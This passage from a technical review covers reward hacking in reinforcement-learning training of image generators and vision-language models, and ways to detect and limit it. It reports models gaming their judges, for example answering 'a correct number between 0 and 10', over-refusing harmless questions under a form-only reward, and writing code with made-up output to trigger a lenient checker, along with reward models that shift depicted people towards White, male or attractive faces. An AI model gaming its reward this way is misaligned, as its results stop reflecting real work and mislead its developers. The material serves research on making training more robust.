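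These grades may be too favourable, though. GPT-4o often overlooked malformed bodies in the tests by Burgess and colleagues, and the paper reports no human ratings of the trained generators. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that grades whether an image's contents look faithful to reality, the small model's score hardly changed, falling from 0.764 to 0.757 with HPS and to 0.756 with ORM.

### Malformed objects under every reward

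All four runs produced malformed objects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for such failures. A reward compresses many qualities into one number, so a warped racket can receive the same score as a sound one. Strong optimisation also pushes the generator towards images unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the model's scores are least reliable for such images.

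To test the scorers directly, the Janus-Pro researchers collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A scorer earned one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Malformed image scored higher | Accuracy |
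|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so HPS and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic score was higher for the malformed image more often than chance would explain, but the defects may not be the reason. Unlike in a perturbation test, the two images could also differ in colour or composition, and the malformed ones may have been more striking.

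Judges with similar accuracy can also have different faults. Grounding DINO and ORM each gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When the scores differed, they favoured the clean image about three times out of four. Their scores are mostly unaffected by malformed objects, whereas HPS gives the two images different scores for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the malformation. In group-relative training, ties would neither reduce nor increase the generator's defects, while HPS would change the generator in ways unrelated to them.

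These failures are not inevitable, since ArtifactReward, a VLM judge that the same researchers tuned to detect artifacts, reached 80%. They also used it to score images during training, and its scores did not rise meaningfully under any of the existing rewards, with either size of Janus-Pro. The existing rewards therefore failed to reduce malformed objects. This doesn't show that they made the problem worse, and the untrained Janus-Pro probably drew many such objects too, so "neglect" may describe this defect better than "exploitation".

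### What reward models do to the people in pictures

A learned taste in images includes a taste in people. Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied it by optimising images without retraining the generator. They used generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step, and adjusted the noise 100 times in whatever direction raised the reward:

new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of (weighted reward + regularisation)

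The gradient shows how a small change to the noise would change the reward, and the regularisation discourages extreme noise. The method shows which pictures a reward model scores highly among those a generator can already make. Training the generator's weights on the same reward could have somewhat different effects.

One test used prompts for full-body photographs of men and women in ordinary situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. An automatic classifier checked the pictures for sexual or otherwise unsafe content, including mild cases. Optimising with PickScore increased the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous web app users, who wrote their own prompts and picked the image they preferred, so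 these increases may well reflect their preferences.

Magid and colleagues searched for noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor at work. They then optimised that noise with a reward model and classified the person in the new picture. Optimising with HPS changed 89.2% of non-White people into people classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. White people were almost always still classified as White. Optimising with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women into men.

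Generators often draw White people when the prompt doesn't specify race, so almost any disturbance of the noise might have had this effect. Magid and colleagues therefore repeated the optimisation, but lowered the reward instead of raising it. Far more of the non-White people kept their original classification, which suggests that the reward models caused much of the shift. The exact percentages are less certain because the classification relied on CLIP features, and CLIP has its own demographic biases.

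When scoring existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the description was unflattering, such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. Group-relative training would not remove such a bias, because it compares pictures generated for the same prompt, which can show people of different races.

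### When the bias comes from human taste

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using a version of HPS as the reward, and a separate face generator using PickScore. They measured attractiveness with a model trained on labelled faces. The faces became more attractive in both cases, and also younger and more often female.

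The shift towards women seems to contradict the shift towards men that Magid and colleagues found with ImageReward, but the two studies used different rewards and prompts. One study used prompts about faces. The other used prompts about people at work, and its reward models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do.

A reward model's bias towards attractive faces can outweigh the prompt. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the noise using HPS as the reward. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the HPS score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. HPS gave higher scores to pictures that contradicted the prompt, although it is supposed to reflect how well a picture matches its prompt.

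To find the source of this preference, the researchers edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 portraits. Of 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from HPS (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). It was not among the top five for the original CLIP, so this link probably came from the preference data.

People show the same bias. In one study, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality rather than personal taste. A reward model that repeats this bias agrees with its human labels, so the bias would look like accuracy in an ordinary agreement test.

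### Text generators that fool the judge

Text generators also learn to exploit the judge. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two VLMs from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes pilot experiments in which the model in training answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a physics question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Such answers appeared after more than 500 training iterations, and some judges gave them high rewards.

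The judges were language models that compared each answer with a known correct one. If the correct answer is 7, a lenient judge accepts "a correct number between 0 and 10" because it does not contradict 7. This exploit therefore shows a weakness in checking answers to visual questions rather than in looking at images.

One exploitable judge can also damage unrelated skills. In another run, the developers trained a model on several kinds of questions together, and it learned shortcuts that fooled the judge for multi-image questions. After step 150, its reward on science and mathematics questions stopped growing, although those had a carefully tuned judge, and its results on benchmarks such as MathVista dropped sharply.

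With captions, the judge does see the image. *CapRL* (2025) reports that captioning models learn to exploit a judge's preference for long or short captions, and its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), gives an example of each. In both examples, the generator is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained with GRPO. UnifiedReward, used as the judge, favoured very short captions, and the generator's captions got worse. An untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, used as the judge, favoured long ones, and the generator wrote lengthy passages with little basis in the image.

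The same generator moved in opposite directions under the two judges. The second result suggests that a generator can exploit the informativeness bias that Zou and colleagues measured. Both judges were small, and *CapRL++* proposes a competing reward, so larger judges might do better than this comparison suggests.

A captioning model may still exploit a judge that checks its captions claim by claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models this way, warns that they may repeat safe details or hedge in ways the judge fails to penalise.

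### Fixed rules and keyword checks

Replacing the judge with rules creates other loopholes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence. The table shows the percentage of answers that a much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as reward hacking.

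| Reward | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Keywords from the answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Keywords from the answer and visual evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Under the first reward, models learned to refuse harmless questions. Checking the answer reduced hacking at every model size, but checking for visual evidence increased it again slightly, because a model could earn that part of the reward by naming objects without using the image properly. Although the larger models exploited the rewards less often, the 32B model trained on form alone gave worse answers than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

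Yao and colleagues also tried a VLM as the evidence checker on questions about charts, where it reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the checker is reliable. However, the tasks differ, and Qwen3-VL-235B both supplied the evidence reward and measured the hacking, so a model that learned to fool it would have appeared to hack less.

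## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

Developers cannot detect exploitation from the training reward, so they need other measurements. It is best to choose these before training starts, because it is tempting to explain away the first bad sign after watching the reward rise for days.

### A monitoring routine

The most useful measurement for detecting exploitation is the score from judges that play no part in the reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to raise its CLIP score and also tracked two human-preference scorers, HPS and HP. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4% and the other two had barely changed. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%.

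Outside judges, meaning those not used in the reward, can share a flaw with the training judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev using HPSv2 as the reward. Its pictures became oversaturated, and its score on UniGenBench, a test of prompt-following, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. But its scores from three outside judges, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, all rose slightly. At least one outside judge should therefore work differently from the training judge, for example by using separate questions to check the prompt's details.

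Averages can also hide images that got worse. Ba and colleagues propose measuring the share of images that every judge scores below the original generator's (the *joint collapse rate*) and the share that every judge scores above them (the *joint domination rate*). With four independent judges and an unchanged generator, each rate would be about 1/2⁴, or 6%, so the baseline for both is 6%, not zero.

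Someone should also inspect images generated from the same prompts and random seeds at fixed intervals. In the HPSv2 run, image quality collapsed at around step 160 while the reward kept rising, so checking every 500 steps would have caught the collapse far too late. A VLM can do some of this inspection. Ba and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of how early collapse looks under each reward model, and GPT-4o agreed with experts on 90.5% of 200 samples, at a cost of $0.015 per check. However, a VLM given a list of known symptoms may miss a new one.

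Two further signs come from the groups of images. The first is diversity, measured as the average distance between the images' features. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fell from 21.8 to 15.6 when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on GenEval without a KL penalty. High diversity is only weak evidence against exploitation, since images with different defects are also diverse. The second sign is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. If it shrinks towards the level of the judge's own noise, the generator is increasingly learning from that noise. But the standard deviation can stay high while the generator exploits a flaw in the judge, as long as some images exploit it more than others.

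The stopping rule should specify the measurements, the size of drop that counts and the checkpoint to return to. A reasonable rule is to stop when the win rate against the original generator falls at two checks in a row, then restore the best checkpoint. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkpoints per run with the original on 1,000 prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the best checkpoint, and GPT-5.4 judged it again. The second judge is important because the highest of five noisy win rates is usually an overestimate. The two judges can also disagree about whether training helped at all, and people should settle such cases. For example, a generator trained only on PickScore won 46.1% of comparisons according to Gemini and 51.7% according to GPT-5.4.

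### KL penalties and early stopping

He et al. measured the drawbacks of a KL penalty. The table shows their results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 was not part of the reward.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
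| KL penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The penalty prevented the damage, but the generator learned much less in the same number of steps. The penalty can also block useful new abilities. When He and colleagues trained the generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, it succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with a strong one.

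GARDO, their own method, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy. It calculates the share of other images in the batch that an image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers:

uncertainty = share beaten on the training reward − average share beaten on the other scorers

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.65 and probably receives the penalty. GARDO also multiplies positive advantages by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which rewards good images that are unlike the rest. It periodically replaces the frozen copy with the current generator. This speeds up learning, but over a long run nothing keeps the generator close to its original state.

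GARDO kept the full GenEval gain and most of the HPSv3 score, though the latter still ended below its starting point. The test used a fixed rule as the reward, so it is less certain how well GARDO works when a VLM judge provides the reward. GARDO also can't flag an image that all three scorers overrate.

Early stopping takes almost no extra effort and limits the damage from a poor reward, but it can only return the best generator that training has produced so far. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the best checkpoint won just 50.7% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by Gemini. For Ideogram 4, another strong open generator, the figure was 26.6%.

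### Several rewards together

Combining rewards should reduce how much a model can gain by exploiting any one of them. In *Pref-GRPO*, training with both HPSv2 and CLIP gave a UniGenBench score of 61.8, compared with 58.8 for HPSv2 alone. This was about the same as the score before training, and adding CLIP did not eliminate oversaturation in the images. Extra rewards can also slow learning. He et al. found that a generator learned to render text more slowly when two general quality scores made up 20% of its reward.

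Ban and colleagues combined preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards. The preference reward comes from a model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare images without knowing which model made them. The faithfulness reward is the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt that a VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, answers with "yes". The constraint reward uses the same VLM to check for content not requested in the prompt. The team standardised each reward separately before adding them, so that none would dominate merely because it had a wider scale.

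The table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, in percent.

| Rewards | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Faithfulness | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| All three | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| All three, constraint only for strict prompts | 64.2 | 56.1 |

Combining the preference and faithfulness rewards worked far better than using either alone, but the generator exploited the combination in a new way, by adding objects that made the requested content easier to recognise. When a prompt asked for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint reward removed some of these additions but turned one background plain white, so Ban and colleagues applied it only to prompts that leave little room for invention.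 This last step improved the results by Gemini's verdicts but made hardly any difference by GPT-5.4's. With PickScore as the preference reward, the results improved by both judges' verdicts.

### Pareto-guided rewards

Adding up rewards requires weights, and the same weights may not suit every prompt. Ba and colleagues (May 2026) also point out that the highest score an image can reach without exploiting the judge differs between prompts. A plain picture of a spoon may never score as high as a sunset. If training pushes both towards the same target, exploiting the judge may be the only way to bring the spoon's score closer to it.

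Their method sets a separate target for each prompt:

1. The generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and four reward models score them.
2. The method keeps the images on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning those that no other image matches or beats on every score while beating them on at least one. If three images score (0.8, 0.6), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5) on two rewards, the first two are on the frontier.
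3. Training moves the scores of weaker images towards the frontier. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, decides which image moves towards which target.
4. GPT-4o checks for early collapse. If it finds any, the method drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Training continues with the remaining reward models and updates the frontier as better images appear.

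Finding the initial frontiers took two hours, about 12% of training time, and each step took 3% longer. The method has to differentiate through the reward model, so it can't use proprietary judges.

Ten annotators preferred the method's images to the original generator's in 76.3% of comparisons, to those from an ordinary weighted sum in 79.6%, and to those from training on HP alone in 61.3%. The study used 300 prompts, but all seven published win rates are exact multiples of 1/93, so each may be based on only 93 decisions. The margin of error for the comparison with HP would then be about 10 points, so choosing one good reward model may bring much of the benefit. Only 17.1% of the method's images beat the original generator's on all four rewards, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative.

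### A reward for a known flaw

None of the rewards in the Janus-Pro runs reliably penalised malformed objects, so *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* adds one that does. ArtifactReward needs only about 200 labelled images and no training of the VLM itself. It starts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a simple question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure looks at the images the VLM got wrong, has a language model suggest reasons and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. The final instructions mention irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and say to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of "no":

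reward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs and tied in 2, for an accuracy of 80%. The next table shows the results of adding it to HPS training. GPT-4o graded the images from 0 to 1.

| Training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
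| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Realism rose in both sizes of Janus-Pro, and in the larger one ArtifactReward more than reversed the harm from HPS. The aesthetic score fell, which the paper attributes to less exaggerated colour, so the drop may partly reflect an improvement. Realism also rose with every other reward tested. Human ratings would strengthen this evidence. ArtifactReward still scores the malformed image higher in about one pair in five, and a generator can learn to exploit those errors too.

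Ban and colleagues reduce that risk by using detectors as a veto. They examined 205 failures of their three-reward generator and found two recurring exploits: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photographic images where the prompt asked for another style. They then had Qwen3.6-27B check for both during training. If it finds one, the image loses any positive preference reward:

preference reward after a veto = min(original preference reward, 0)

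When a detector flags an image, the veto cuts a reward of +1.2 to 0 but leaves a reward of −0.5 unchanged. Passing the check adds no reward, so the generator has nothing to gain from optimizing for the detector. The veto clearly worked better than adding the detectors' verdicts as a further reward, with a win rate of 63.5% against 52.6%, as judged by Gemini. But it did not make the generator better overall, since training without any detectors reached 64.2%.

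### How normalisation inflates noise

Some exploitation may come from the training algorithm as well as the judge, since dividing by the group's standard deviation makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Suppose four images score 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.83. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.0122, so the advantages are:

−0.82, 0, −0.82 and +1.63

If the judge's noise is around 0.02, these advantages mean almost nothing. Wang and colleagues call this an *illusory advantage*. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on language-model agents, shows that a lower bound on the noise in the update is inversely proportional to reward variance, so halving the standard deviation of rewards quadruples the bound.

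The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both quality and diversity when the reward was noisy and finely graded, but made little difference when it was sparse and noise-free. In He and colleagues' runs on images, it raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, presumably because the reward's consistent biases remained.

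### Pairwise win rates

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons. A VLM compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

win rate = comparisons won / (group size − 1)

If the comparisons rank the four images in the order of their scores, with one of the two tied images winning their comparison, the win rates are 0.33, 0.67, 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues argue that this wider spread prevents inflated advantages. But the method then divides by the standard deviation again, which gives:

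−0.45, +0.45, −1.34 and +1.34

Replacing scores with win rates leaves the advantages about as large as before, even when the images are nearly equal, but an image no longer gets extra credit for winning by a large margin. If one image out of eight has an extreme score and the rest are equal, its advantage is 2.65 with scores, but at most 1.53 with win rates from a consistent ranking. This limits how much an extreme exploit is rewarded. Win rates also help if the judge compares images more reliably than it scores them.

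Training FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts gave these results:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Converting the same scores to win rates accounts for only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench. The rest came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that compares images directly. Wang and colleagues still call the relative objective the key to stability, and in their sample images the conversion alone greatly reduced the unnaturally dark style that UnifiedReward's scores had encouraged. They report no human ratings of the trained generators' images.

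The conversion adds almost no computation, so it is worth trying with any scorer. Direct comparisons increased the time per training step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen. They still reward whatever the judge consistently prefers.

### A reward that keeps learning

In all these methods, the reward models themselves stay fixed while the generator searches for their weaknesses. A larger reward model may resist longer, as *RewardDance* claims, but *The Image as Its Own Reward*, from November 2025, instead updates the reward model during training. The method, Adv-GRPO, starts with eight reference images per prompt, made by the generator Qwen-Image. Whenever the generator in training scores higher on average than the reference images, the method treats this as a sign of exploitation and retrains part of the reward model to tell the two sets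 apart:

loss = −log R(reference image) − log(1 − R(generated image))

Here R is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an image is a reference. If generated images score highly because of gaudy colours that the references lack, retraining lowers the reward for those colours.

With PickScore as the reward model, Stable Diffusion 3 trained with the new method reached a PickScore of 22.78, nearly matching the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO. Twelve expert evaluators preferred the new method's images to Flow-GRPO's for quality in 70% of comparisons. With the reward that checks rendered text, they preferred the new method's images for aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons, but that version adds a fixed score for CLIP similarity to the reference images instead of updating its reward.

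A third version trains a small classifier on features from DINO, an image encoder trained without captions. Evaluators preferred this version's images to the original generator's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. It also won over 70% of comparisons on aesthetics and quality against a generator fine-tuned directly on reference images, so imitation alone does not explain the gain.

The references largely determine what the generator learns. When the references were anime pictures, the generator learned to draw in an anime style. If the references all contain a subtle flaw, nothing trains the reward model to penalise it. The method reduced but did not eliminate PickScore's tendency to lower image quality. It also requires good reference images and extra training for the reward model.

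### Whether exploitation disappears or moves

Ban and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. On their 1,000 test prompts, the generator trained without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204, and the one trained with the veto clearly lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups, so the veto-trained generator avoided 112 of the other's losses but had 142 new ones. It won more often on clean text and faithfulness, while the generator trained without detectors did particularly well on composition and style.

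This suggests that the failures moved, but does not prove it, because each generator comes from a single run, and two runs with identical rewards might also fail on different prompts. A second run with a different random seed would show how much of the change is due to chance. The difference was useful either way, since averaging the two generators' trained weights raised the win rate to 66.0%, as judged by Gemini.

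In blind votes on Arena, the combined generator was rated 69 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The preference reward was trained on votes from the same site, so other users might see a smaller gain. Overall votes also don't show what got worse, and the main evaluations of these remedies cover prompt-following, appearance and variety, but not, for example, the shifts in race and gender that Magid and colleagues found.

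After adding a remedy, a developer should check that the targeted flaw has become rarer and search again for failures. People who have not seen the list of known exploits should compare the new images with those from the original generator and describe in their own words whatever looks worse.

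## Whether a weaker judge can train a stronger generator

Generators improve during training and from one release to the next, while a developer may keep the same judge for months. At some point, the judge may be the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much this holds the stronger model back. Their concern was how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used small language models as stand-ins for the people. A small model labelled examples, a much larger one trained on those labels, and the researchers measured how much of the gap between the two remained:

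gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy)

A large model that only copied the small one would score 0. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Large models usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, as a reward model does.

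### Three meanings of "weaker"

A judge may be weaker than the generator because it has fewer parameters, sees less, or is less skilled at the generator's task. It can have one of these weaknesses without the others. In one experiment below, the judge has more than four times as many parameters as the models it judges, but can't see the image. Most VLM judges can't generate images, so they are less skilled than an image generator at its task.

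A weaker judge can still be useful because, as with self-rewarding models, checking an image is often easier than making one. If the generator already draws some horses with four legs and some with five, the judge only has to score the four-legged ones higher, not teach the generator to draw them.

A weaker judge can train a stronger generator only if it can perceive the differences that matter. In tests by Parthasarathy and colleagues, GPT-4o was barely better than chance at recognising impossible body positions, and a generator can't learn anatomy from such a judge, however many images it scores. The argument that checking is easier than generating is also weaker for answers about images, because a judge often has to read a chart to check what it shows, and reading the chart is most of the work of answering.

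Checking can also get harder as the generator improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of text models, describes a verifier that judges answers without access to the correct one. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible.

### Random and systematic errors

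Suppose a judge picks the better image in 75% of ordinary pairs. It also likes oversaturated colours, so when only one image in a pair has this flaw, it picks the better image just 30% of the time. If 10% of the pairs are of this kind, its accuracy is:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 70.5%

A second judge is right on 70.5% of pairs of every kind, and its errors are random. An agreement test can't tell the two judges apart, but training can. With the second judge, the better image wins more often whatever the pair looks like, so the errors mostly slow training down. With the first judge, the oversaturated image wins 70% of the pairs in which it appears alone, and the flaw spreads. Once half of the pairs contain one flawed image, the judge's accuracy is:

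0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 52.5%

More verdicts make the difference larger. If the judge's verdicts on a pair are independent, taking the majority of nine raises its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 75% to 95%, but lowers it on flawed pairs from 30% to 10%.

The judge's accuracy can recover even as the images get worse. If a share f of all images is oversaturated, the share of random pairs with exactly one oversaturated image is 2f(1 − f). This is about 10% when 5% of images are oversaturated and also when 95% are. At 95%, the judge's accuracy on pairs of new images returns to 70.5%, because most pairs no longer differ in saturation. People who label only the latest outputs could miss the problem, which is another reason to compare those outputs with the original generator's images.

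### Controlled experiments with faulty checkers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. They introduced errors into the checker and trained small language models on its verdicts. Random errors mostly delayed learning, even when the checker wrongly rejected or accepted up to half of the answers. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models stopped using that format.

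Checkers that wrongly accepted answers for a systematic reason did more damage. One accepted near misses. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, which left the model little to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Another accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy then stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a faultless checker. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%. A model can write "Certainly" and still work out the answer properly, but with "python" the models learned to write code and make up its output.

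The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one case, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer made training collapse, while accepting them on both sides merely made it stall, despite the higher error rate. The outcome depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained by doing so. The image generator that learned to write a number beside its turtles had found such a trigger.

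Models also tolerate random reward errors only up to a point. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were wrong. In another study, the best reward reached in training was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

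Burns and colleagues found the same contrast without reinforcement learning. They made sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. Models trained on labels with random errors became far more accurate than the labels, but models that could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors hardly improved on the supervisor.

### Image classifiers with weaker teachers

Burns and colleagues also ran a small test with images, in which they trained classifiers on labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier that is right 56.6% of the time. The classifiers were built on two versions of the image encoder DINO. The one with the weaker encoder reached 60.7% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with the true ones. The one with the stronger encoder reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with the true ones. With AlexNet's labels, the stronger encoder was more accurate but closed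 less of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with true labels, 42% compared with 58% for the weaker encoder.

In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained larger classifiers on the predictions of smaller ones, using a loss that gives more weight to the student's own prediction when its confidence is high. In five pairings, the students were 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate than their teachers. In one, a teacher with 66.9% accuracy produced a student with 74.7%, while the same student reached 80.4% when trained on true labels. The teachers had presumably learned from the same training photographs, so their labels for those photographs may have been more accurate than their test accuracy suggests.

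These results show that a model can become better at classifying images than its teacher. But a classifier fits a fixed set of labels, whereas a generator in reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs and repeats whatever the judge overrates. Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, so their results probably understate the risk of training generators with weak supervision.

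### SpectraReward: judges from 4 to 235 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test with an image generator. They trained BAGEL with SpectraReward, their prompt-likelihood reward, and changed only the judge between runs. The table shows the trained generator's scores with each judge. All judges except the one marked "pretrained only" had also learned to follow instructions.

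| Judge | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 3-12B, pretrained only | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
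| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL's own image-reading branch | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Within the Qwen family, the gains peaked with the 30-billion-parameter judge, and the 235-billion-parameter judge did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. These differences are at most 1.5 points and each judge has only one score, so some may be due to chance. The model family had a larger effect. On short TIIF-Bench instructions, the generator trained with Gemma 3-4B scored 4.6 points higher than the one trained with InternVL3.5-14B.

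A judge's total size is also a poor guide to how much computation it does. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 8B model, and the largest judge uses 22 billion.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the reward depends mainly on basic captioning ability, which stops improving at a moderate model size, and that more of the largest models' capacity goes to reasoning and following instructions. The Gemma results fit this idea, since the pretrained version did at least as well as the instruction-tuned one on every test. But nobody has measured the judges' captioning ability to confirm it.

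### The generator's own branch as the judge

With its own branch as the judge, BAGEL achieved the highest GenEval score and came within half a point of the best outside judge's result on TIIF-Bench. The paper calls this version Self-SpectraReward and attributes its success to how closely the judge matches the generator. The two branches share a vision encoder and learned from the same data, so the judge reads images in a way that suits the generator.

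Self-judging's lead on GenEval seems to depend on features that an outside judge never sees. BAGEL's image-reading branch can also receive features from the encoder that its generation branch uses. In the paper's test without those features, self-judging scored 87.8 on GenEval and 83.6 and 84.7 on TIIF-Bench, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B.

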